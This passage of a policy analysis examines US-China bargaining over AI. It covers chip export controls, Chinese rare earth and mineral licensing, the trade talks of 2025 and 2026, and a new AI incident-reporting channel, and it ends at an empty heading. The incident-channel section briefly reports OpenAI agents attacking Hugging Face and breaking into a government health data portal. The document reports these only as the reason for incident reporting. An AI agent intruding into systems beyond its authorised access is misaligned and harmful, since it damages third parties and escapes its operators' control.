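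China's reluctance to buy the H200 weakens the critics' argument that access to American chips keeps China dependent, because a chip much stronger than the H20 should have been tempting. Beijing may have concluded after 2022 that it could never rely on American supply again. In that case the controls did push China towards self-sufficiency, but relaxing them now would not reverse the decision. China also wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so nobody can say how much of the present effort the controls caused.

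How long the leverage lasts depends mainly on how fast Chinese production grows compared with American supply. If Chinese production starts at 2% of American supply and that ratio doubles every year, it would reach 32% after four years and 64% after five. That would be very fast, because American supply is growing too. If the ratio doubled every two years, it would reach about 11% after five. The bottlenecks in equipment and memory make the slower case look more likely for now, though no one has forecast either path reliably.

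To escape most of the pressure, China would need only enough chips to train competitive models and run them for its own customers. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. The United States could therefore lose much of its leverage while still making far more chips than China. Using that leverage could also speed the loss, because each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, even if training takes longer.

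## How much leverage do rare earths and other minerals give China?

China can halt production in foreign factories within weeks or months by withholding small quantities of refined metals and magnets. It can therefore respond to American chip restrictions by restricting these exports, which constrains how hard the United States can use chips to press for a limit on AI development. The Straits Times reports that Chinese mineral controls helped persuade the United States to back down in the 2025 trade war. China will have this leverage until other countries can refine the metals and make the magnets themselves.

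### From mine to magnet

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Permanent magnets account for about 95% of the value of the rare earths that industry uses. The strongest magnets contain two light rare earths, neodymium and praseodymium, and often small amounts of two heavy ones, dysprosium and terbium, which improve performance.

A mining company digs up rare earth ore, crushes it and concentrates the useful minerals. Even a rich deposit usually contains less than 10% rare earths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* (2026). A separation plant then divides the concentrate into oxides of the individual elements. Separation is difficult because the elements are chemically very similar, and the plant may also have to remove and dispose of radioactive thorium or uranium. Other plants turn the oxides into metals, mix the metals into alloys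 and make magnets from the powdered alloys.

China's share of the rare earth supply chain grows at each stage, from mining to magnets. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. In 2005 it made only about half of the magnets.

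The United States mines more rare earths than any country except China but depends on other countries to process them. The US Geological Survey estimates that American mines produced 51,000 tonnes in 2025 and Chinese mines 270,000 (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths*). In 2021 the United States made only 120 tonnes of rare earth compounds and metals and exported most of what it mined. By 2025 it made 8,900 tonnes but still relied on imports for 67% of its consumption.

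### How a licence can stop a factory

China can stop shipments without forbidding them. Suppose an American carmaker buys motors whose magnets contain Chinese dysprosium. Since April 2025, the Chinese magnet maker has needed a licence to export those magnets. Officials can ask who will use them, request more documents or leave the application unanswered. The carmaker then has no refusal to challenge and no delivery date to plan around, and its assembly line stops when it runs out of motors.

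Carmakers could easily afford to pay more for rare earths, but paying more would not get them an export licence. Rare earths account for less than 1% of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would add 0.1% to the cost of a car.

Licensing also lets officials choose between customers. They can approve magnets for a carmaker and withhold them from a missile manufacturer, or treat one country more harshly than others, as China did when it tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026. China has given selected exporters general licences, which cover repeated shipments, but it could presumably withdraw them.

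### Which minerals matter to chips, data centres and weapons

Gallium, germanium and antimony are not rare earths. Refiners recover gallium mainly while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and germanium mainly from zinc ores and coal. Several countries mine antimony, and China accounted for 36% of world mine output in 2025, a much smaller share than it has for gallium.

Weapons makers need rare earths, antimony, germanium and gallium. Guidance systems and smart missiles contain rare earths, ammunition contains antimony, and infrared lenses and satellite solar cells contain germanium. Gallium compounds are used in radar and other military electronics, and *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) finds that they have no effective substitute in many of these defence uses.

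AI depends on the minerals less directly. The main processors that train AI models are made of silicon. Gallium goes into more specialised chips, including some in high-performance computers and the lasers in optical equipment. Germanium goes into the optical fibre that carries data, and data centres contain rare earth magnets. A shortage could delay construction of new data centres but would not stop the ones already running.

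A ban on shipments to the United States would also miss much of the chip industry, because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The suspended rare earth rules of October 2025 pose a greater threat to AI because they would cover goods made outside China.

### What China has restricted since 2023

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023 and announced restrictions on antimony a year later. In December 2024 it imposed two bans on exports to the United States. The first covers dual-use goods for American military users or military purposes. The second covers gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for any American buyer, and tightens checks on graphite. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) says the second ban forbids these exports "in principle", which leaves officials some room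 for exceptions.

On 4 April 2025, after Trump announced his tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule applied to every destination and covered magnets containing these elements. In October China added europium, holmium, erbium, thulium and ytterbium, along with more processing equipment and technology.

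The October rules would also have required a licence to trade parts made anywhere in the world if they contained Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese rare earth technology. A German company, for example, might have needed Beijing's permission to sell an American customer a motor with a magnet containing Chinese rare earths. Washington claims similar authority over foreign goods made with American chip technology.

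China suspended the October rules and the US-specific minerals ban for a year in November 2025, after the truce in Busan. It extended both suspensions in November 2026. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the extension for the rare earth rules, and the extension for the minerals ban followed two weeks later.

| Chinese measure | Destination | Status in early December 2026 |
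|---|---|---|
| Licensing of gallium, germanium and antimony | All countries | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to military users, December 2024 | United States | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, December 2024 | United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licensing of seven rare earths and related magnets, April 2025 | All countries | In force, with general licences for selected exporters |
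| Five more rare earths, and rules on foreign-made goods, October 2025 | All countries | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Beijing could escalate in stages if the trade talks failed, because the two suspensions expire on different dates. The wider rare earth rules could return on 10 January and the minerals ban on 27 January. China could also slow shipments before either date by delaying licences under the April 2025 rules, which it never suspended.

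### What the controls did to trade

China's April 2025 licensing rules did the most visible damage. Exports of the seven elements and their magnets fell sharply in April and May. On 9 May, five weeks after the rules began, an association of American parts makers warned officials that car production was at risk. Several production lines in the United States and Europe then shut down, according to S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026).

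Magnet shipments recovered only partly at first after China began issuing licences. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) reports that China sent 352.8 tonnes of rare earth magnets to the United States in June 2025, about seven times as much as in May but 52% less than in June 2024. These figures imply that shipments had fallen from about 735 tonnes in June 2024 to about 50 in May 2025.

Companies still complained of unpredictable licensing in the second half of the year. In May 2026 the White House said China would address American shortages of several minerals, including yttrium and scandium, which suggests the problem had persisted. China's summary of the same talks didn't mention rare earths.

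China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States did less to reduce supply, though it raised prices:

- **Gallium:** American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms, even though the ban was in force for most of the year. The average price rose by about 30%.
- **Germanium:** American imports of the metal fell by 67%, which Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, attributes to the ban. But imports of germanium dioxide rose, so the total germanium content of both fell by only about a quarter. The European price of the metal rose from $3,150 to $5,380 per kilogram between January and October.
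- **Antimony:** Imports of antimony oxide rose from 24,000 to 39,000 tonnes, while the average price of the metal more than doubled, according to Klochko (2026), in *Antimony*.

Other countries probably made up much of the shortfall. Belgium and Germany received just over half of China's germanium metal exports in the first nine months of 2025, and had supplied about half of American imports of the metal in previous years. Some Chinese germanium may have reached the United States through them. Almost all primary gallium comes from China, so much of the gallium that Americans bought from other countries was probably Chinese too.

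Licensing exports to every country makes this kind of detour harder, because it can also limit what intermediaries receive. But it harms countries that have no dispute with China. European carmakers lost production in a dispute that began with American tariffs, and European governments now have the same reason as the US government to look for other suppliers.

The IEA estimates that fully implementing the rare earth controls would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, including over $1.5 trillion in the United States. American imports of rare earth compounds and metals cost just $165 million in 2025, excluding magnets and finished goods. The $6.5 trillion figure measures production that depends on these materials, not how much a country would lose if it had stocks or if China licensed most shipments.

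### Minerals and chips compared

| | Chinese rare earths and magnets | American AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Weeks to a few months, once factories use up their stocks | Months to years, because developers keep the chips they already have |
| Ease of reversal | New licences revived shipments within about two months, but buyers outside China continued to pay more | Officials can approve sales, but Beijing may discourage purchases, and the United States can't recall chips it has sold |
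| Cost to the country using the lever | Little lost export revenue, but high prices abroad help competitors | Lost sales of expensive chips, and more customers for Huawei |
| Time until the target finds substitutes | Probably most of a decade for magnets and heavy rare earths; less for some other minerals | Probably several years, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows |

Chinese mineral controls can do damage faster than American chip controls, which weakens any American attempt to force China to accept an AI limit by cutting off chips. Chinese developers would keep training models on the chips they already had, while a halt in magnet exports could close American factories within a few months. Washington would face pressure from manufacturers and their workers before the chip shortage slowed Chinese AI much. Offering China chips in exchange for accepting the limit would avoid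 this problem because it would give Beijing no reason to retaliate.

A stockpile could remove much of China's advantage in speed. According to the IEA, countries outside China could maintain a reserve covering a year of exposed imports of magnet rare earths and magnets at a net operating cost of about $200 million. In February 2026 the White House announced Project Vault, a $12 billion plan for a critical minerals reserve. But buyers would need Chinese supplies to fill much of such a reserve quickly, and Beijing could limit export licences.

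China also weakens its own position when it uses mineral controls. In early 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium cost almost three times as much. High prices make new mines and refineries outside China more attractive to investors. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public finance to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, though they had paid out much less. China would probably get more from an occasional delay, or the threat of one, than from a long embargo that made every customer look for other suppliers.

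A data centre can use a chip for several years, but a carmaker needs new magnets for every car it builds. If the United States traded chips for minerals and the deal collapsed, China could keep using the chips it had received, while American factories would soon need more magnets. A large American stockpile of minerals and magnets would make the exchange more even.

### Can the United States replace Chinese supply within a year?

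Trump said in Manila on 17 November 2026 that within ten months the United States would catch up with China in rare earths and have everything it needed. He gave no production figures, and Fakti.bg's *The US will catch up with China in rare earth elements* notes that he did not say whether he was counting other countries' output. Berliner Zeitung's *Seltene Erden* adds that he might have meant American mining or American industry's whole supply, which are very different targets.

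The United States will not catch up with China in mining by September 2027. To do so, it would have to increase its 2025 output more than fivefold, and its output grew only 12% that year.

Meeting American demand, measured by weight, looks more achievable. American output of compounds and metals roughly doubled in 2025, to 8,900 tonnes, while consumption was about 27,000 tonnes. If output doubled again in both 2026 and 2027, it would exceed 2025 consumption.

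However, the total weight of rare earths is a poor guide to whether factories will have the elements they need. Catalysts are the largest American use of rare earths, and they contain a lot of cheap lanthanum and cerium. Lanthanum oxide cost about $1 per kilogram in 2025, compared with $69 for the neodymium-praseodymium oxide used in magnets. A carmaker that needs dysprosium cannot use lanthanum instead. Dysprosium is a heavy rare earth, the group that the United States is weakest at separating.

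The US government is trying to fix this through MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California. In 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $500 million of the company's shares, lend it $150 million to expand heavy rare earth separation, and guarantee it a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium. At the 2025 average price, the government would have owed the company $41 per kilogram, but by April 2026 the price in North America had reached $120, above the guaranteed minimum. The guarantee matters most if Chinese suppliers cut prices to drive out a competitor.

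MP's second magnet plant should open by 2028, well after Trump's deadline. In 2024 the Defense Department set a goal of a complete mine-to-magnet supply chain by 2027. It might meet that goal for some weapons without supplying the whole car industry. The administration is also investing $150 million in Niron Magnetics, a Minnesota company that makes magnets without rare earths.

Jack Lifton, co-chairman of the Critical Minerals Institute in Toronto, doubts that money alone can quickly reproduce "an industrial system that took decades to develop" (McLaughlin 2026, *Trump Says US Rare Earths Production Will Match China's Within 10 Months*). This is partly because, according to the IEA, refineries outside China cost 20% to more than 150% more to build and on average about 50% more to run. The IEA also says that one process for improving magnets needs equipment that has only one supplier outside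 China, which reportedly charges more than ten times the Chinese price.

Even with planned expansions, existing magnet plants outside China would meet well under 20% of non-Chinese demand in 2035. Announced new projects would narrow the gap but not close it. The IEA estimates that closing the gaps in mining, refining and magnet-making would cost about $60 billion over ten years. Governments can afford that, but it would still take years to order equipment, train workers and prove that a new magnet meets customers' specifications.

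Users can also reduce their needs. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan worked with its manufacturers to use less, and its total demand is now 30% below the 2010 level. The United States could do the same, though redesigning motors and weapons also takes time.

Some of the other minerals may be easier to replace, even where China's share is larger. The United States used only about 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025. Countries including Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan have stopped producing primary gallium but together retain capacity for an estimated 100,000 kilograms a year. Restarting about a fifth of that capacity would cover American consumption, if governments paid the extra cost and the old plants still worked. The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987, and the Pentagon has funded only a demonstration plant in Louisiana. Antimony mining resumed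 in Montana in 2025, and a company began building another mine in Idaho.

### Tariffs, farm purchases and market access

Tariffs are the most flexible of the other levers, because a government can raise or lower them by any amount. On 25 November 2026 Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over what it called excess manufacturing capacity. VOA reports that China's Commerce Ministry asked for talks but reserved the right to respond. The tariff would reduce Chinese exporters' sales, but American importers would pay the tax and pass some of it on to customers.

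Lower tariffs would also be a safer concession than chips, because they would do little to help Chinese AI companies catch up. But they may be worth too little to secure a limit on AI development. If each government removed a 20% tariff on the $30 billion of goods in the September plan, the direct saving on each side would be at most $6 billion a year. That alone is unlikely to persuade China to slow an industry it regards as a source of economic growth and national power.

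China can put pressure on American farmers by buying its soybeans elsewhere, mainly from Brazil. Farmers can lose much of a season's income, and they have considerable political influence. But Washington can compensate them with subsidies, whereas subsidies can't replace the magnets a factory is missing. A promise to buy more farm goods is easy for Beijing to make and for Washington to check, although China would be paying for food it needs anyway.

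Both governments can also restrict access to their markets, and Chinese manufacturers would struggle to replace the US market. Such restrictions work best against companies that still expect to sell in the other country. Now that Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, Beijing can no longer threaten to take those sales away, though it could offer to restore them.

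## What have US and Chinese negotiators linked so far?

Since 2025, American and Chinese negotiators have several times agreed to ease export controls in return for the other side easing its own, and they have also traded tariff cuts for purchases of goods. No known agreement between them trades a limit on AI development for anything else. But since September 2026, the same two officials have discussed both trade and AI in their meetings, so either government could now propose such an exchange without setting up new talks.

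| Talks | Trade and export controls | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None | Discussion of risks |
| Geneva, May 2025 | Lower tariffs | None |
| London, June 2025 | Recent US export curbs lifted in return for rare earths for civilian buyers | None |
| Busan, October 2025 | Each side suspends recent export controls; lower tariffs | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New boards for trade and investment | Plan for a safety protocol |
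| Washington, September 2026 | Longer truce; plan for tariff cuts on up to $30 billion of goods each way | Regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Talks on farm purchases | Spoken understanding on military decisions |

### The Biden administration's AI talks

The Biden administration kept AI separate from trade. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss only the risks of AI, and by McGuire's account the Chinese diplomats used the meeting to complain about chip controls. In its own summary of the meeting, China also objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. But as far as anyone has reported, the diplomats did not say what China would do about AI risks in return for looser controls.

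In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. No reported trade concession accompanied the pledge, and probably none was needed. Neither government wanted to let a machine decide whether to use its nuclear weapons, so neither gave up anything it valued. A limit on AI development would require both to give up much more.

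### Geneva and London, 2025

Trump's negotiators went to Geneva in May 2025 to talk about tariffs. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) describes the result as lower Chinese tariffs and an end to Chinese retaliation, while the United States kept a baseline tariff on Chinese goods. The two governments also issued their first joint statement on trade in many years. Beijing soon complained that an American warning about Huawei's AI chips had broken the understanding. American manufacturers were also still short of rare earths.

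Export controls therefore dominated the next talks, in London in June, where Washington agreed to lift its newest curbs in return for rare earths. According to Firstpost's *US, China leave issue of military-use rare earths, AI chip curbs unresolved* (2025), which relays a Reuters report, China offered six-month licences to American buyers outside the defence industry and a "green channel" for faster approval of trusted companies.

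Each side withheld goods that the other's armed forces might use. China would not approve exports of specialised magnets used in American fighter jets and missiles, and the United States kept its curbs on advanced AI chips. Two people briefed on the talks told Reuters that Chinese officials appeared to tie progress on rare earths to an easing of the chip curbs. Bessent said there would be no "quid pro quo" between rare earths and the chip curbs.

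These accounts don't necessarily conflict. China may have asked for the exchange and the United States may have refused, which would explain why both restrictions stayed in place. But the evidence that China asked is weak. Both sources were anonymous, they said only that the officials "appeared" to make the connection, and neither government answered Reuters' questions.

Bessent's denial looked weaker a month later, when Washington decided to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a less powerful chip than the ones at issue in London. Lutnick said the administration had made the H20 part of the deal for magnets, and Bessent himself said the United States had used the chip in its negotiations in Geneva and London. Chinese officials said Washington had acted alone. If the Americans were right, the United States traded AI chips for minerals, but not for a limit on AI, since neither side mentioned any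 restraint on what Chinese companies could build with the chips.

Firstpost also quotes Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, who thought the Trump team took "a few punches in the nose" before accepting that China would no longer sign one-sided trade deals.

### Busan, October 2025

In Busan the United States suspended the "affiliates rule", an export control that had a real security purpose. The Commerce Department keeps a list of foreign companies that American exporters cannot supply without a licence. In late September 2025 the rule extended these restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. It was meant to stop listed Chinese companies from buying American equipment through unlisted subsidiaries, which the old rules sometimes allowed.

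The following month, China announced its wider rare earth controls, which would cover foreign-made goods. After Trump and Xi met, each government suspended its new measure for a year, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the two suspensions together. Washington also took 10 percentage points off the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl, a synthetic opioid.

The affiliates rule was only a month old, so Washington had not relied on it for long. The same was true of the ethane controls it bargained away in June. But officials had written the affiliates rule to close a long-standing gap in the export controls, and suspending it let Chinese technology companies use that gap again. Busan is therefore the clearest case so far of the United States trading a security control for minerals. The ban on Nvidia's best chips stayed in place, and China promised no restraint in AI.

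China suspended some of its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals and kept others in force. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) overstates this concession, listing a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on these minerals. Unlike abolished controls, which China would have to decide to reimpose, suspended controls return on a fixed date unless China acts to prevent it.

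The same fact sheet lists Chinese promises to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl and to end retaliation against American chipmakers. So the Busan deal was a package covering drugs, farm goods, minerals, tariffs and technology. It could have included AI safety too, but nobody is known to have proposed that.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May put AI on the leaders' agenda. During the summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He said the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead".

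That explanation fits a leader that thinks it can safely talk, but it doesn't suggest that Washington was ready to make concessions for an agreement. The formal results were about trade and the general relationship. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", support each other as hosts of the G20 and APEC summits, and create a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

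Greer said chip export controls were not a subject of the talks, but the controls may still have influenced what China wanted. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, concluded that Beijing hoped to extend the truce and head off new American tariffs and export controls. Good relations would serve that aim even if nobody mentioned chips, because the United States would be more reluctant to spoil them with a new restriction.

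Chinese academics were fairly optimistic about the AI side of the visit. Fudan University (2026) published an assessment saying the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the American specialists' forum DigiChina was more cautious, describing the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

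### How AI joined the trade talks

By July the two governments were preparing their first official AI dialogue under Trump. Asia Times (2026) reported that frontier AI risks and intellectual property protection were expected to lead the agenda. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. Bessent had said almost the opposite in May. If each government thinks the other is negotiating from a weaker position, each will expect the other to make the larger concession.

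The trade talks were going less well. Bessent and Greer spoke to He Lifeng on 30 July, and Bessent said afterwards that he expected China to meet its commitments on rare earths and farm goods in full. He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures. According to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026), a person familiar with the talks complained that China had adopted measures meant to deter lawful American national security actions, and warned that further escalation would "have consequences". Bessent and He Lifeng had by then met regularly for a year and a half, on subjects from tariffs and rare earths to TikTok (TTNews, 2026).

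The same pair also took up AI. On 20 September they met in New York for what China's Commerce Ministry counted as the eighth round of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, is almost entirely about trade despite its title. Its only sentence about AI, at the end, confirms that the teams discussed the subject but gives no details. The Commerce Ministry later called this the first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first under Trump, since the Geneva meeting took place two years earlier.

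Bessent had already told a congressional committee that he was "the person who manages the relationship with China on AI". According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he said at the same hearing that Chinese developers stole from American models through distillation, and that it was very important to keep advanced chips from other countries. He was therefore publicly defending the chip controls in the same month as the first dialogue, although he was the American official best placed to trade chips for a limit on AI.

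### Washington, September 2026

Xi's visit to Washington a few days later gave the dialogue its formal structure. The governments also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from getting worse, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

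Both governments published the AI results in similar terms, and the differences in wording don't affect what either side must do. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two versions. The Chinese Foreign Ministry listed a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The White House used "super intelligence" where the Chinese text used "AI", and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. China said the next exchange would take place in November, and the White House said by November.

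The White House put AI and trade in the same fact sheet. According to a summary by the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, the trade part included the planned tariff cuts, a working group on obstacles to farm trade, and a Board of Investment to discuss opportunities and barriers. The two sides were still working on American concerns about rare earth shortages, eleven months after the White House announced the effective end of China's controls. Nothing in the summary makes the AI dialogue conditional on the tariff cuts or mineral shipments.

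The published terms do not specify what happens if one side fails to deliver, as a deal that exchanged one concession for another normally would. Such a deal might, for example, let the tariff cuts lapse if China failed to report an AI incident. That condition would be hard to write because the governments have not yet decided what counts as an incident.

### What the Super Intelligence Dialogue would do

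The arrangement has two parts, a dialogue and an incident channel. In the dialogue, officials discuss risks and benefits, and Bessent expects them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The incident channel is a separate line for urgent messages. According to Berkowitz, some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Bessent focused on the channel in the talks before the Washington summit.

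The channel is meant for incidents like two that occurred in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese hospital network in the same way, Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and might suspect US intelligence services. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an event was not a deliberate attack.

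For a warning to arrive in time, several people would have to act quickly:

1. The company would have to notice what its agent had done and report it to its own government.
2. Officials would have to judge whether the incident was serious enough to tell the other country.
3. They would then have to reach someone in Beijing who understood the technical details and could alert the people in charge.

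In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notification. California has such a reporting rule, but the United States has no national one. Triolo also thought that the channel would need dedicated technical staff and that its survival would depend on how well each side protected sensitive information. The two governments have not publicly settled any of these steps.

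Experts disagree somewhat about which incidents should count. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents during research. Deliberate attacks are much harder to include, because a government that ordered one would not report it.

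Chinese commentators have described a more demanding system. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that often explains the official view of trade talks, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article proposed that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk and set deadlines for reporting incidents, with consequences for a side that failed to report. It also called for bringing more countries into the discussion. It cited an anonymous source on the Chinese negotiating team, who said that time had been too short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November.

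None of these proposals would limit AI development, but a shared definition of serious loss of control could later become part of a limit, for example as a test that a model must pass before release. In a 24 November opinion article in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. Binding requirements of this kind would limit AI development, but Abiri was writing as a commentator and not for either government.

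Bessent and He lead the dialogue. They chaired the September session together, and officials prepared the next one through the trade consultations, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. This gives AI the attention of two senior officials who can make decisions on tariffs and minerals. It also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes, because officials who cancel a trade meeting may cancel the AI session too. The Geneva talks of 2024 were less exposed to trade disputes, but they didn't continue.

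At a panel discussion reported by VOA, McGuire said the dialogue's limited results in Washington might already be close to the most the relationship could allow for now. China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. He still thought talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, three days after the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Neither leader announced progress on chips. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump asked Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with farm trade because it is easier than AI or chip controls.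 He added that a farm deal would also help Trump in agricultural states after the midterm losses.

The claim that the leaders agreed on AI guardrails comes from Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports an agreement in its headline, but the article relies on Trump's remarks to NBC, in which he did not define the guardrails. He was describing a shared opinion, and companies could not tell from it what they would have to change.

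The Chinese accounts are even vaguer. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only Xi's general appeal for cooperation on AI risks and human control. Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's text had the same message and mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

Bessent went further on CNBC the next day and described the understanding on military decisions. No written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. So there are three versions of what the leaders agreed, and only the mildest is in an official Chinese text. The leaders may have said more in private than the ministry published, but an understanding that only one side describes in detail is weak evidence of a commitment.

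It is also unclear what the military understanding would require. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. Under the looser reading, an officer could approve a day's bombing in the morning and let software choose every target. Neither government has published rules or a way to check compliance.

Trump and Xi probably did not sign an AI safety pact in Shenzhen. Neither side's published account, as reported in the press, mentions one, and Bessent would probably not have promoted an unwritten understanding as a major achievement if the leaders had signed something stronger.

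In the same interview, Bessent also said that rivalry over AI would not affect the understanding and that the new restrictions on remote access to chips were going ahead, The Straits Times reports. He did not offer to relax the restrictions in return for a firmer Chinese commitment.

### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no other known report gives that date. The caption to Abiri's article, published three days earlier, still described the next dialogue as set for November. No confirmed account of a meeting on the 27th has appeared in either country's statements or in the press.

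The session may have gone ahead quietly, as the first one nearly did. The governments may instead have postponed it or decided that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was enough. The Straits Times reported that Bessent had presented the Shenzhen summit as an occasion to advance the dialogue, so American officials could reasonably say they had kept the September promise.

The session may or may not have taken place, and knowing which would help show whether AI and trade are linked in practice. If China called it off because of the new chip rule, then China made talks about AI safety depend on access to chips. If the session went ahead 11 days after Washington announced the rule, that would suggest China was keeping the two issues apart.

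### Has anyone exchanged an AI limit for a trade concession?

US and Chinese negotiators are not known to have exchanged concessions on trade or technology controls for limits on AI development, and the two governments have not announced any joint limit. They have agreed to talk, to warn each other about incidents and, according to Bessent, to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these agreements would require a company in either country to train a smaller model or delay a release.

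But the lack of public evidence does not rule out a private deal, since the two governments have made unpublished understandings before. The public learned of the tacit bargain behind the truce mainly when each side accused the other of breaking it. Officials' denials do not rule out a deal either, because Bessent's denial in London was about chips and rare earths, and Greer's statement in Beijing was about chip controls, not a limit on AI.

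The evidence against a secret cap on training is better. The governments would have to tell the companies to obey it, and many employees would notice when large projects stopped. Trump said on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he would not let anyone stifle AI, and two weeks later one of China's senior AI advisers said that China should not restrict it. The United States also tightened access to chips just before the summit, while a secret bargain would more likely have required loosening it. A hidden limit on frontier development is therefore very unlikely.

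Smaller private bargains would be much harder to detect. China might have agreed to join the AI dialogue partly to discourage new chip controls, which would fit the aims CSIS described in May. American officials might have delayed a restriction to protect a summit. Either would be a loose form of linkage, though without any limit on AI.

The November chip rule evidently did not stop the two leaders from talking about AI. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi still discussed AI with Trump two days later, and China then extended the suspension of its minerals ban. This is only a rough test, and it does not show how China would respond if the United States asked for a real limit on AI development. China had little to lose from a conversation, and it could demand chips once the Americans asked for a major concession.

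Chan told The Straits Times that a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thought Trump was willing to talk because Trump was confident that the United States was ahead. On that view, Washington might become less willing to talk if China caught up, even though China would then have more reason to accept an equal limit.

### What is due next

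Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Trade talks have a fuller schedule than AI talks. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its farm working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that the group announced no specific agreements and no date for another meeting.

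The newest dispute is over the 20% tariff on Chinese goods that Washington proposed on 25 November. According to Ámbito, it is part of a wider plan for tariffs of up to 20% on 14 economies, including China, the European Union and India. China called the threat a "political manoeuvre". The tariff would cover far more trade than the cuts agreed in September. It would also give Trump something new to withdraw in return for Chinese concessions, much as the curbs on ethane did before the London talks. But because the plan covers many countries, he probably did not design it mainly for use against China.

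The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and China's suspended mineral controls could return the same month. If Trump and Xi do not extend the truce in Miami, Bessent and He will have only a few weeks to do it, and they are also the officials responsible for the AI dialogue.

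## Has linking security limits to trade worked before?

Governments have sometimes persuaded others to accept security limits by offering trade, money or technology, or by threatening to withhold them. This approach has worked best on states weaker than the ones asking. The United States also tried to exchange trade for concessions from the Soviet Union, a rival of roughly equal military strength. That exchange collapsed, but talks on limiting nuclear missiles continued without it.

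### When adding an issue helps

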